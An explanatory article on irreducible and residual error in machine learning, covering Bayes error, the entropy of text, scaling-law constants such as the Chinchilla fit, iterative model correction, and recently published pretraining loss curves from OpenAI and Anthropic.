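# Irreducible error in machine-learned systems, and when it is acceptable

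## What residual error is, and how models are corrected

Residual error is the error that a machine-learned system still makes after the training and correction done so far. A speech recogniser that mishears one word in fifty has residual error, and so does a driverless car that brakes hard for a plastic bag. To reduce it, developers repeatedly collect failures, change the training data, the model or the rules around it, retrain, and release the new version. This process raises the questions of whether there is an error rate that no further correction can remove, and how people decide that the remaining error is acceptable. Both depend a good deal on what counts as error and where the error comes from.

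### Measuring error

Error is simplest to measure in classifiers, programs that sort inputs into classes such as "spam" and "not spam". A classifier's error rate is the share of cases it gets wrong. *Practical estimation of the optimal classification error with soft labels and calibration* (Ushio, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) defines it more exactly as the expected frequency of mistakes on cases independent of the training data. The cases must be independent because a program that merely stored its training examples would make no mistakes on them but could still fail on everything new. Developers therefore keep some examples out of training and count the mistakes on this held-out test data.

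Language models output probabilities, so their error needs a finer measure. Given some text, a model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of a word). Its cross-entropy loss, also known as log-perplexity, is the average negative logarithm of the probabilities it assigned to the tokens that actually came next, so higher probabilities for those tokens mean a lower loss. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". Suppose, with invented figures, that the model gives "really" a probability of 0.05 after "I", "like" 0.25 after "I really", and "chocolate" 0.02 after "I really like". The negative natural logarithms are 3.00, 1.39 and 3.91. Their average, about 2.8, is the loss in nats, which is about 4 bits if the logarithms are taken to base 2.

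### Where error comes from

Jiao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Error Analysis of Deep Learning*, take as their baseline the error of the best conceivable predictor, and split whatever a trained network adds to it into three parts. The result is a sum of four terms:

error of the trained model = irreducible error + limits of the model class + limits of the data + limits of training

Irreducible error is the part that no model could remove, given the same inputs and the same target. In classification it goes by the name of Bayes error. The model class is the set of functions that a chosen design can express; a design that can draw only straight boundaries will misplace some cases if the true boundary curves. Limits of the data arise because a finite sample gives a rough picture of the whole population of cases, and limits of training because the algorithm may stop short of the best fit to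 its sample. Everything except the irreducible part is reducible error. (What Jiao and colleagues prove is an upper bound and not an exact equality, but the bookkeeping is the same.)

Reducing one term of the error can increase another. *Stochastic, Distributed and Federated Optimization for Machine Learning* (2017) points out that the best model in a richer class has less error, but training can overfit, which means fitting chance patterns in the sample. More data reduces overfitting, but training then usually needs more computation to come equally close to the best fit.

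Wrong labels can cause irreducible error. Suppose that anyone could tell the cats from the dogs in a set of photographs, but one photograph in ten, chosen at random, has the wrong label. Ushio and colleagues use a similar set-up as one of their examples. A classifier that identifies every animal correctly will agree with the labels 90% of the time. No model can do better, because nothing in a photograph shows whether its label is wrong. In general, the Bayes error is the probability of the less likely label, averaged over all inputs. Here that probability is 0.1 for every photograph, so the Bayes error is 10%.

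A classifier that mistakes the animal in 5% of the photographs scores 86%, not 85%, because one in ten of its mistakes matches a wrong label. Of its 14% measured error, 10 points are irreducible and 4 are reducible. Carefully relabeling the test photographs would remove the 10 points too, because they came from the clerk's mistakes rather than the difficulty of telling a cat from a dog.

For real tasks the Bayes error has to be estimated, and the estimates can mislead. The makers of CIFAR-10, a standard image collection, found pictures by searching for each class by name, then shrank them to 32 by 32 pixels. A later project had about 50 people label each shrunken image. Ushio and colleagues show that a Bayes error estimate based on those people's disagreements is higher than the actual error of a modern image model, which errs on 0.05% of a two-class version of the test. No model can beat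 the true Bayes error except by luck. The estimate applied to a different task, predicting how people would label a blurry picture. For GoEmotions, a benchmark of emotion labels on short online comments, *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation* (2026) estimates that at least about 33% of the error is irreducible for any model, but warns that such figures depend on the estimator.

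On a finite test, luck can push a model's score above the Bayes limit, even though its expected accuracy cannot exceed that limit. *ProbabilityBench* (2026), a benchmark that provides the exact probability of every answer, separates this expected accuracy from accuracy on one sampled set of answers. With 500 test photographs and the careless clerk, chance alone typically moves a perfect classifier's score by a little over one point in either direction.

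Cross-entropy loss has the same structure. Write p for the true probabilities of the next token and q for the model's. The loss is the average of −log q over tokens that occur with probabilities p. Since −log q equals −log p plus log(p/q), the average comes apart into two terms:

cross-entropy(p, q) = entropy(p) + gap(p, q)

Entropy is the average surprise that remains for a perfect predictor. The gap between a model's loss and the entropy, called the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is never negative, and it is zero only when the model's probabilities equal the true ones. Suppose that after "I really like" people write "chocolate" half the time, "coffee" a quarter of the time and "tea" a quarter of the time. The entropy is 1.5 bits, and even a perfect model would have that loss because people finish the sentence differently. A model that gives the three words probabilities of 0.25, 0.25 and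 0.5 has a loss of 1.75 bits, so the gap is 0.25 bits. With real text, researchers can measure only the total loss and have to infer the entropy, for instance from scaling laws, the curves they fit to the loss as models and data grow.

### Irreducible, given the inputs

The phrase "given the same inputs" matters in the definition because error that is irreducible with one set of inputs can be reducible with another. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey, uses a coin toss, the textbook case of pure chance, as an example in which no extra context or training data would allow a better prediction than 50%. That holds for a predictor with no measurements of the toss. *Probability, physics, and the coin toss* (Mahadevan and Yong, 2011) describes the mathematician Joseph Keller's analysis of an idealised coin that has no thickness, spins end over end, meets no air resistance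 and does not bounce. Its upward speed determines how long it flies, and its spin then determines how far it has turned when it lands. A coin that flies for half a second at 20 turns a second makes ten full turns and lands as it started. At 21 turns a second, it makes ten and a half turns and lands the other way up.

Real coins behave much the same under controlled conditions. Engineers at Harvard built a mechanical coin flipper for the statistician Persi Diaconis. Texas Public Radio's *The Not So Random Coin Toss* (2004) reports that coins that left it in exactly the same way landed in exactly the same way. Prediction gets harder as the coin goes faster, because the ranges of speed and spin that give heads become so narrow that the margin of error in any practical measurement spans several, and the odds return to even.

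Statisticians call uncertainty from chance aleatoric and uncertainty from missing knowledge epistemic. In *Sources of Uncertainty in Supervised Machine Learning*, Gruber, Schenk and colleagues (2023) conclude from an example with dice that one can tell the two apart only relative to a particular model and particular data. They also object to the common assumption that a flexible enough neural network makes the choice of model harmless, because it presumes that every relevant input is available and free of measurement error.

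The point also applies to language models. *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who asks for a post announcing a research position. The request doesn't specify length, tone or audience, and further training on other people's requests cannot settle what this user wants, but a clarifying question might. So a developer who has reached the irreducible error for the present inputs can still try adding another sensor, another record or another question to the user. Adding an input changes the problem, and the irreducible error changes with it.

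### One round of correction

The sums above also assume that the test cases resemble the cases in use. This often stops being true after release, because users bring new requests and the world changes. This is one reason developers practise iterative correction, the cycle of finding failures, changing the system and releasing it again. *Adaptive Data Flywheel* (Shukla, Knowles and colleagues, 2025) documents one round of this cycle at NVIDIA, on an internal assistant that answers questions for more than 30,000 employees.

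1. Log the failures. In three months users marked 495 answers with a thumbs-down.
2. Sort them into failure types, classes of situations that the system handles wrongly for the same reason. The team found 26 routing errors: a question about vacation days in Canada, for example, went to the component for public holidays and not to the one for company policies. About 16 more, by extrapolation from a sample of 250, were rephrasing errors, such as a wrong expansion of a department's abbreviation. The other 453 were neither.
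3. Add data or rules. For rephrasing the team had four usable examples, from which a larger language model generated 5,000 synthetic ones. A developer can also write a rule by hand, or add abstention, where the system declines a doubtful case and passes it to a person.
4. Retrain. Rephrasing accuracy rose from 73.8% to 77.5%. Routing accuracy stayed at 96%, with a model about a tenth of the size.
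5. Check for regressions, cases that the old version handled correctly and the new one does not.
6. Redeploy. Shukla and colleagues recommend a release to a small group of users first, with a procedure for going back.

The fix removed only about a seventh of the rephrasing errors, measured on synthetic questions. If the same proportion held in live use, it would have prevented roughly two of the 495 complaints. Most of the complaints involved neither of the two error types that the team repaired.

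A repair covers more cases when the developer defines the type of failure more broadly. In *Stop Reactively Patching Your Model Every Time*, Chang, Shen and colleagues (2026) compare a fatal 2023 crash involving an automated driving system and a parked fire truck with a 2025 incident involving the same system and a parked school bus. They infer that the developer had probably patched only the fire-truck case, although the underlying fault concerned any public service vehicle that stops in traffic with pedestrians nearby.

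The regression check matters because retraining a model on its failures can make it worse overall. *Pioneer Agent* (Atreja, White and colleagues, 2026) automates the whole correction cycle for small language models. It separates true failures from labeling mistakes, mixes some of the old training data into the new, and accepts an update only if it breaks at most two test cases the model previously got right. On a benchmark of simulated usage logs, plain retraining on the logged failures lowered performance by up to 43 points, while *Pioneer Agent* maintained or improved performance in all seven scenarios. The logs were synthetic and deliberately noisy, so the 43-point drop is better read as a warning than as a typical loss.

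Developers run more checks before release when failures can injure people. The driverless-taxi company Waymo says in *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) that it follows the same cycle, using software to flag poor driving and a simulator to test each fix. It also uses simulation to find some rare events before its cars encounter them on the road (Waymo, 2026). Safety-relevant updates must then pass the twelve acceptance criteria in Waymo's *Safe to Deploy* (2025).

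### Loss, task error and harmful failure

People discussing residual error often conflate three quantities: average loss, the error rate on a task, and the rate of harmful failures in use. One can change without the others. If a model raises its probability for a correct answer from 0.6 to 0.9, its loss on that answer drops from 0.51 to 0.11 nats, but the error rate doesn't change because the answer was already its top choice. Raschka notes that log-perplexity measures next-token prediction, not success at tasks, although he finds that it tracks perceived performance surprisingly well.

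Error rates are a poor measure of harm because they count every mistake equally. Chang and colleagues note that the "errors" of a driving system range from fast, tight turns to crashes. A version that makes fewer mistakes could still cause more injuries if more of them are dangerous. Harmful failures therefore need their own rate, with its own denominator. Waymo, for instance, reports serious-injury crashes per mile driven, and puts its rate at less than a tenth of the human rate. Harm also depends on the safeguards around the model, such as a separate check on its output or a person who can step in. Safety engineers use the term residual risk for the probability and severity of harm that remains after all such safeguards.

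### Four views of the floor

An error floor is a level that measured error approaches but does not fall below as correction continues, whatever the cause. It can be well above the irreducible error, because correction may fail to remove mistakes that a better method would. There are four main views on whether correction leads to an error floor, and why.

On one view, noise and ambiguity in the data set a floor on error that even a perfect model could not get below. But new models, new inputs or new ways of training have lowered error levels that once looked final. Others expect rare failures to keep appearing however much a model is corrected, because failures have a long tail of many types that are each rare but together make up a large share of the total. Correction may also cause some of the error, when a change that fixes one behaviour damages another.

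## The view that the floor lies in the data

The case that some error belongs to the task itself is strongest for text prediction, because even a perfect model's loss would equal the entropy of the text. Nobody knows the true probabilities needed to calculate that entropy for English, so researchers have estimated it indirectly, first with human guessers and later with language models.

### Shannon's guessing game

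In *Prediction and Entropy of Printed English* (1951), the mathematician Claude Shannon began with letter counts. If all 26 letters were equally likely, each would carry 4.7 bits. Accounting for how common each letter is lowers that to 4.14 bits, using pairs of letters lowers it to 3.56, and using triples lowers it to about 3.3. His letter tables stopped at triples, so to go further he used people, since anyone who speaks a language implicitly knows a great deal about its statistics.

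In a first trial, someone guessed a short passage one character at a time and got 89 of 129 characters right. The mistakes fell mostly at the beginnings of words and syllables, where several continuations were still possible. The main experiment used 100 samples from a biography of Thomas Jefferson, and the subject kept guessing each character until the guess was right. With no preceding text, the best first guess is a space, which is right 18% of the time, but with 100 preceding characters the subject's first guess was right 80 times out of 100.

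Shannon used a thought experiment to estimate entropy from the guesses. Each character is replaced with the number of guesses it took. An identical twin of the subject, who would make the same guesses in the same order, could recover the text from these numbers, so they contain as much information as the text. The frequencies of the numbers, most of which are 1s, give an upper bound on the entropy of 1.3 bits per character when the subject knows the previous 100 characters. The same frequencies give a lower bound of 0.6 bits, which the entropy would equal if all the characters still possible at each point were equally likely.

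Only a lower bound can show that the error has a floor, and Shannon's lower bound is less reliable than his upper bound. He proved it for an ideal guesser and then applied it to a human one, relying on rough calculations suggesting that the difference did not matter. His samples were also small. His estimate of the upper bound rises from 1.7 bits with 13 known characters to 2.1 with 14, even though more context cannot raise the true bounds.

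Researchers now use language models as the guessers. Zhong, Sivan and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Chunking and the Entropy of Natural Language*, ran a model over 925 stories from Reddit and found an average loss of 2.56 nats per token. At three to four characters per token, that is 0.9 to 1.2 bits per character, which is within Shannon's range. This is also an upper bound, because the loss includes the model's own errors. The entropy also depends on how much text the predictor can see. Scheibner, Smith and Bialek (2025), in *Large language models and the entropy of English*, found that in many cases it keeps falling as the context grows to at least 10,000 characters, whereas Shannon thought that his curve was flattening at around 100.

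### A constant in the learning curve

Another way to estimate a floor is to train larger and larger models and extrapolate their losses. Hestness, Narang and colleagues (2017) laid the groundwork in *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically*, where they found that error in translation, language modelling, image recognition and speech recognition fell as a power law of the amount of data, so each doubling of the data cut the error by about the same percentage. They expected the curves to end in a region where irreducible error dominates.

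Hestness and colleagues included a constant in some of their translation learning curves. They had kept the model size fixed, and they interpreted the constant as the error that remains once such a model has reached its capacity. A larger model should have a lower constant. A learning curve can therefore flatten for reasons unrelated to the data.

*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) reported no flattening over the range it covered, but argued that the trends must eventually level off because language has non-zero entropy. Two of its trend lines cross at about 1.7 nats per token and contradict each other beyond that point. The paper conjectured that the crossing point gives a rough estimate of the entropy.

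Later that year Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling*, made the reading explicit. They fitted losses on images, video and generated mathematics problems with a curve of the form

L(x) = L∞ + (x₀/x)^α

where x is the size of the model or the computation spent on training it. The second term shrinks towards zero as x grows, and L∞ is the loss that remains. Henighan and colleagues took L∞ to be the entropy of the data and the shrinking term to be the gap between the model's probabilities and the true ones.

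Henighan and colleagues' results for images support this. If the constant belongs to the data, the fit to model size and the fit to computation should give the same value, and they nearly do. For images of 8 by 8 pixels, the fit to model size gave 3.12 nats per token and the fit to computation gave 3.13. For 32 by 32 pixels, the values were 2.20 and 2.21. The values for mathematics problems differed more, at 0.28 and 0.14, perhaps because of a training setting. For language, Henighan and colleagues said they could not yet obtain a meaningful estimate.

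They also stated that this reading assumes an infinitely large transformer (the type of network behind most language models) with unlimited data could match the true distribution exactly. Otherwise, part of the constant would come from a permanent shortcoming of transformers. A loss close to the constant also didn't mean that little was left to learn. When they retrained their image models to classify pictures, classification kept improving with model size even after the original loss had almost levelled off.

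### The Chinchilla law

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, estimated the constant for text. They trained over 400 models with between 70 million and 16 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network), on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens, and fitted the final losses with

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The formula divides the loss in the same way as the four-part sum of Jiao and colleagues. E is the irreducible part, which Hoffmann and colleagues said should correspond to the entropy of natural text. The second term is the loss added by having only N parameters, and the third is the combined loss added by limited data and limited training. The fit gave E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28, with the loss in nats per token.

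The law takes its name from Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters that the team trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. For Chinchilla, the second term is 406.4 divided by 70 billion to the power 0.34, or 0.083. The third is 410.7 divided by 1.4 trillion to the power 0.28, or 0.163. The predicted loss is then about 1.94, of which 1.69 is the constant. On this estimate, further scaling could have lowered the loss by no more than a quarter of a nat, and even halving the third term would have taken about 12 times the data.

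Two years later Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, tried to reproduce the fit. They didn't have the original losses, so they recovered 240 of them from the colours of the points in a published chart. Fitting the same formula to these points gave E = 1.82, with a standard error of 0.03. The original team confirmed that the discrepancy arose mainly because their fitting program had averaged the errors instead of summing them, so it stopped before reaching the best fit. For the same model, the two versions compare as follows.

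| Fit | Constant E | Model-size term | Data term | Predicted loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hoffmann and colleagues | 1.69 | 0.083 | 0.163 | 1.94 |
| Besiroglu and colleagues | 1.82 | 0.081 | 0.075 | 1.97 |

The predicted losses differ by less than 0.04 nats, but the constants differ by about 0.13, and the part of the loss that scaling could still remove shrinks by more than a third. Curves can therefore give substantially different estimates of the floor even when they predict nearly the same loss for a real model.

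Shannon's range of 0.6 to 1.3 bits per character is too wide to show which constant is better. At three to four characters per token, 1.69 nats is 0.6 to 0.8 bits per character and 1.82 nats is 0.7 to 0.9, so both fall within it. Both fits are also dated, since they describe models from 2022 or earlier on one company's mix of text, and another mix would have a different constant.

### Is the constant the entropy?

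A floor provably exists because no predictor can have an expected loss below the entropy, not even the omniscient one in *Information-Theoretic Foundations for Neural Scaling Laws* (2024). The proof holds for a fixed source of text, a fixed input (including how much preceding text the model sees) and a fixed target, but it doesn't show how high the floor is.

Measured losses don't give it either, because they don't show how much of the loss is inherent, as *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models* (2023) notes. The values 1.69 and 1.82 are therefore inferred from the shape of a curve. E is the entropy only if the formula holds far beyond the models anyone has trained and ever larger models can match the true distribution.

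There are reasons to doubt both conditions. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) found that the Chinchilla formula, fitted to small training runs, predicted the loss of larger runs less accurately as the difference in computation grew. Reading E as the entropy means extrapolating the same formula to infinity.

A constant can also appear where no entropy explains it. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) studied networks that compress a language model's internal activity and then reconstruct it. The researchers expected no irreducible loss, because a large enough network of this kind can reconstruct its input perfectly. But the curve fitted substantially worse without a constant. They could only guess at the reason, suggesting that some of the activity may have very little structure and be slow to learn.

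Diffusion language models fill in missing tokens over several passes, whereas ordinary ones write from left to right. *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025) defines the irreducible loss, E, as the entropy of the process that generates the data, yet reports a higher E for diffusion models than for ordinary ones. That entropy can't depend on the model, so at least one of the two values must include something else, such as a weakness of the model or of the way its loss is calculated.

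The standard interpretation of E is still entropy, as in *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026). There is good reason to believe that text has some positive entropy, but much less reason to trust a published value to within a tenth of a nat.

### Predicting how fast the loss falls

If the floor lies in the data, the statistics of the data might also explain how quickly models approach it. *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language* (Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues, 2026) shows that the statistics do explain this, at least for small models with limited data, using a theory that requires only two measurements of the text.

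One is how fast the connection between tokens fades with distance. A token says something about the next one, less about a token ten places on, and so on. Cagnetta and colleagues find that the correlation between tokens n places apart falls roughly as n^−β. A model has to learn these correlations from a finite sample, and in a sample of P tokens chance alone produces apparent correlations of about 1/√P. Distant tokens become useful only once their real correlation stands out from this noise. Setting n^−β equal to 1/√P gives the longest distance at which that happens:

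usable context ∝ P^(1/(2β))

The other measurement is how much the extra context helps. Write H(n) for the entropy of the next token given the previous n tokens, and H(∞), called the entropy rate, for what remains when the context is unlimited. The difference between them falls roughly as n^−γ. Putting the usable context in place of n gives the learning curve:

loss − H(∞) ∝ P^(−γ/(2β))

More data lengthens the usable context, and longer context lowers the entropy the model faces. The derivation assumes that a model quickly learns to use context well once that context becomes usable. This assumption held when Cagnetta and colleagues checked it for contexts of up to 12 tokens, but they expect it to fail for shallow networks.

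They tested the theory on two collections of text. For TinyStories, a set of short stories generated by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, γ is 0.325 and β is 0.88, so the predicted exponent is 0.325/(2 × 0.88), or 0.185. For WikiText, a set of Wikipedia articles, γ is 0.265 and β is 0.94, so the predicted exponent is 0.141. Ten times as much TinyStories data should make the usable context 3.7 times as long and remove about 35% of the excess loss. Halving the excess loss would take over 40 times the data on TinyStories and nearly 140 times on WikiText.

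The learning curves of models trained from scratch agreed well with these predictions without any adjustment. The test isn't completely independent of the models, since γ comes from the losses of trained networks (there are far too many possible long contexts to estimate it by counting). But several architectures gave consistent values, which suggests that γ is a property of the text.

This supports the view that the data govern the learning curve, but it is not evidence about the height of the floor. H(∞) enters the derivation only as the level that the loss approaches, and the exponents would be the same if it were zero. The experiments also cover usable contexts of a few tens of tokens, while the largest current models can take in more than 100,000. The same researchers note that a different type of network can learn simple artificial languages faster than the theory predicts for transformers,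 so the predicted speed may not be an upper limit.

### A ceiling for any task

Majumdar (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, extends the argument from text prediction to any task in which a model receives an input X and should produce an output Y. The reliability ceiling of the task is

R* = I(X;Y)/H(Y)

H(Y) is the entropy of the correct output before anyone sees the input. The mutual information, I(X;Y), is how much seeing the input reduces that entropy, in bits. The ceiling is therefore the fraction of the uncertainty about the output that the input removes.

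Suppose a shop prints greeting cards in 16 equally popular designs, four for each of four occasions. The entropy of an order is 4 bits. A customer names the occasion but not the design, which leaves four possibilities, or 2 bits. The input has removed 2 of the 4 bits, so the ceiling is 0.5.

The proof uses the data-processing inequality, a standard theorem of information theory. Processing a message can lose information about its source but cannot add any. A model turns the input X into some internal representation T, and turns T into its answer Ŷ. If the model has no other access to the correct output, each step can only lose information about Y:

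I(Ŷ;Y) ≤ I(T;Y) ≤ I(X;Y)

Dividing by H(Y) gives the ceiling. The argument does not depend on the model's size, design or training, so it applies to every possible model with the same input and target.

The theorem limits mutual information, not the share of correct answers, so a ceiling of 0.9 does not mean "at most 90% correct". In the card shop the ceiling is 0.5, but the best possible guess at the design is right only a quarter of the time. A shop that consistently mixed up the occasions, sending wedding cards for birthdays and so on, would get every order wrong and still reach the ceiling, because one could still tell from its output which occasion the customer had named.

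Majumdar then divides the shortfall, 1 − R*, into two parts. The resolvable gap comes from information that exists but is missing from the input, and a developer can close it by adding that information. The subjective gap comes from matters with no fixed answer, and Majumdar holds that nothing can close it. If the customer's past orders show a preference that rules out two of the four designs, adding them to the input raises the ceiling from 0.5 to 0.75. If the customer picks between the last two on a whim, the remaining 0.25 is subjective.

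The two gaps add up to the whole shortfall only if the input and the missing context together fully determine the output. Purely random labelling mistakes, like the careless clerk's in the photograph example, would leave part of the shortfall outside both gaps.

Tasks fall into three groups under this scheme. Formal proofs and arithmetic have neither a resolvable gap nor a subjective one. Factual questions and medical diagnosis have only a resolvable gap, which retrieved documents or further tests can close. Creative writing and open-ended advice have both gaps.

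As evidence, Majumdar compares benchmark scores. On most writing benchmarks, the leading models have similar scores well below the maximum, while on mathematics benchmarks where their scores are similar, they are nearly perfect. This fits the scheme but is weak support for it, because the similar scores could come from a fault that today's best models share and a later model won't have.

Whether a gap is subjective also depends on how one defines the target, a choice the theorem does not settle. If the task is to write the exact poem a certain poet would have written, most of the uncertainty will remain whatever the model knows. If the task is to write a poem that a certain reader likes, the reader's comments on a draft become useful input. Majumdar makes a similar point about code. Many programs can meet the same specification, so the ceiling is below 1 if the target is one programmer's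 exact text, but it is 1 for a fully specified task if the target is any program that passes the tests.

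## The view that observed floors keep moving

A plateau shows that error has stopped falling for a particular training method, dataset and test. People who expect floors to keep moving argue that most plateaus end when developers change one of these. They can point to a scaling-law constant that shifts with the training data, and to a loss curve at OpenAI that stayed nearly flat for almost three years and then dropped. On some benchmarks, much of the remaining error came from mistakes in the answer key.

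### A constant that depends on the training data

If the constant E in a scaling law were simply the entropy of text, it could depend on the text used to test a model but not on the text used to train it. Ardalani, Kang and colleagues (2026) provide the data to check this in *How Text Quality Interventions Reshape Neural Scaling Laws for LLMs*. They made 23 training sets from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. They produced fourteen by filtering, for example by removing offensive pages, garbled text or near-duplicates. The other nine contained text that a language model had rewritten as clearer prose, questions and answers, or textbook chapters.

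The team trained over 2,000 models, with 100 million to 8 billion parameters, on these sets. For each training set, they then fitted the usual formula on 21 kinds of test text, including e-mails, legal opinions and Wikipedia. All five fitted numbers, including E, changed with the training set. The chart of E for one series of filters extends down to 10^−45, which is zero for practical purposes. Nobody thinks e-mails or legal opinions are perfectly predictable, so a value like that must come from the fitting, not the text.

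E was also a poor guide to which training set was better. When Ardalani and colleagues ranked the 14 filters by E on different kinds of test text, the rankings had an average correlation of only 0.34, where 1 means the same order. For the rewritten sets the correlation was 0.54, lower than for any other number in the formula.

Mismatched data can produce part of such a constant. In the earlier example of "I really like", the entropy was 1.5 bits, and a model that gave "tea" too high a probability had a loss of 1.75. Suppose it learned to do this from an endless supply of text by tea drinkers. Its loss on the original text will level off at 1.75 bits, however large the model is and however much more of the tea drinkers' text it is trained on. Training on text from a wider group of people will remove the extra 0.25 bits.

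The constant also depends on the input and the unit. Scheibner and colleagues found that the entropy of English often keeps falling as context grows, up to at least 10,000 characters, so a model with a longer context has a lower floor. Loss per token depends on the tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, because longer tokens are harder to predict.

Even the falling part of the curve may be less uniform than the formula suggests. In *What Scales in Cross-Entropy Scaling Law?*, Yan and colleagues (2026) split the loss into three components and measured them in 32 models. Only one shrank as a power law of model size. It reflects how far down the model's list of guesses the correct token tends to be, much like the guess numbers in Shannon's experiment. The other two hardly changed and made up a growing share of the loss in larger models. The total loss can therefore flatten while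 the ranking of the guesses keeps improving steadily.

### OpenAI's loss record

Evidence from the largest models was scarce until November 2026, because companies treated their losses as trade secrets. *Perplexity and Intelligence*, by OpenAI's chief scientist (Pachocki, 2026), then reported the losses of OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT. All were tested on the same held-out sample of the company's own code. The paper gave these results as part of a proposal that developers use loss to agree on common limits.

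Aubard (2026), in *OpenAI dévoile ses chiffres internes*, puts the loss at about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4. The Chinese news report *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (机器之心, 2026) gives 0.904 for GPT-4o, 0.761 for GPT-6.2 Astra and 0.732 for a model that OpenAI had not released by November 2026. A loss of 0.99 nats corresponds to a geometric mean probability of 37% for the correct next token, compared with 40% at 0.904 and 48% at 0.732.

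Nearly all of the fall in loss since GPT-4 came in 2026. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, by the commentator Mowshowitz (2026), notes that GPT-5.2 had almost the same loss as GPT-4, which was nearly three years older. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, written for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to the record, leaving out the unreleased model. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. The factor of seven is uncertain, and 机器之心 gives a range of about 4 to 10.

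By late 2026, the loss was 0.17 nats below the floor of about 0.9 that one would have inferred from the flat stretch a year earlier. GPT-4.5, a larger model that OpenAI released during the flat stretch, had already reached 0.876, a sign that 0.9 was not the limit.

### Why the loss fell

One explanation is better algorithms, meaning methods that reach a lower loss with the same amount of computation. Under the Chinchilla formula, when model size and data grow at a steady rate, each step reduces loss by less than the one before, so the curve should flatten. A steepening curve therefore requires either a change in method or a sudden increase in scale.

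There is direct evidence that methods improved at Anthropic, a competitor of OpenAI. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed in December 2026 that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, were trained with fewer than 10^26 arithmetic operations. Faisal (2026) reports in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* that this is far fewer than outsiders had assumed. This doesn't show that OpenAI's improvement had the same cause.

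A pseudonymous forum commenter (gw, 2026, *gw's Shortform*) argues that the jump mostly reflects delay. On this account, OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, while its researchers kept finding ordinary improvements and the available computing power kept growing. Around March 2026, it then solved its problems with large training runs and could use everything that had accumulated. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had described a model from that time as two years of research coming to fruition at once. The commenter does not claim to be certain of this explanation, but calls it the null hypothesis and criticises METR for leaving it out.

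If the cause is a backlog, it will run out and the loss should soon return to a slower decline. A lasting improvement in research methods could instead keep the loss falling quickly. Telling these explanations apart requires knowing how much computation each model used. Raschka asked for a version of OpenAI's chart that would show this, with training computation instead of the date on the horizontal axis.

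Which of the two is right matters little for the question of floors, though. In either case, the flat stretch came from how OpenAI was training its models, and the models could still learn plenty from text that had seemed nearly exhausted.

A third possibility, which would undermine that conclusion, is that the shape of the curve is a measurement artefact. Mowshowitz reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects this. Mowshowitz doubts it but allows that it is possible, noting that OpenAI says the held-out sample is small. The chart may also not correct for a change of tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o.

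A change of tokenizer could have hidden progress. Suppose, with invented figures, that a passage of code takes 1,000 tokens and a model's average loss is 0.90 nats per token, for a total of 900 nats. A new tokenizer with longer tokens covers the same passage in 950 tokens. A better model with a total loss of 855 nats on the passage would still average 0.90 per token. If something like this happened, models improved during the flat stretch, but the later fall would need a different explanation.

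The small sample matters less for the trend than for the level. Every model was tested on the same code, so an unusually easy or difficult sample would shift all the losses in the same direction. The sample still limits how far the result generalizes, because one company's code is a narrow kind of text. A model trained on more code of a similar style could improve on this sample without predicting English any better.

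### Anthropic's curve

Data from a second laboratory make a pure artefact less likely. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, answered Pachocki with the losses of Anthropic's own models. Kaplan was also one of the researchers who interpreted the scaling-law constant as entropy in 2020. According to 机器之心, the loss fell from 0.313 for Claude 1 in March 2023 to 0.279 for three successive Sonnet models between June 2024 and February 2025. It was 0.250 for Mythos Preview in April 2026 and 0.225 for an unreleased model in November.

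This curve, which uses different data, also has a flat stretch followed by a steeper fall, but the change is milder. The loss fell by about 0.020 a year from Claude 1 to Mythos Preview and by about 0.043 a year from then until November, roughly twice as fast. This comparison somewhat overstates the change, because the last point is a model Anthropic was still using only internally, while the earlier models are plotted at their release dates.

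Some plateaus may have a mundane cause. The three Sonnet models have the same loss to three decimal places, so they may well share one pretrained network that Anthropic then trained further in different ways. If so, the loss stayed flat in those months because Anthropic released no newly pretrained model.

Faisal reports Kaplan's warning that Anthropic and OpenAI each measure loss on their own data and in their own units, so only the shapes of their curves are comparable. Anthropic's 0.225 and OpenAI's 0.732 therefore don't show that Anthropic's models predict text three times as well. The difference in units alone could account for the gap. If a token of code covers three to four characters, OpenAI's 0.732 nats per token is 0.18 to 0.24 nats per character, a range that includes Anthropic's figure. This doesn't establish that Anthropic measures loss per character, but it does show that the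 raw numbers can't be used to rank the companies or to estimate one company's floor from the other's.

### Equal loss, unequal ability

A plateau in loss does not always mean a plateau in the errors that users notice. Loss and those errors used to move together. Du and colleagues (2024) found that a model's pretraining loss predicted its performance on 12 varied datasets, regardless of model size or the amount of data. Even then, plateaus on some tasks were misleading. Performance stayed at the level of random guessing until the loss fell below a threshold, so the task scores alone would have shown no progress as the model approached that point.

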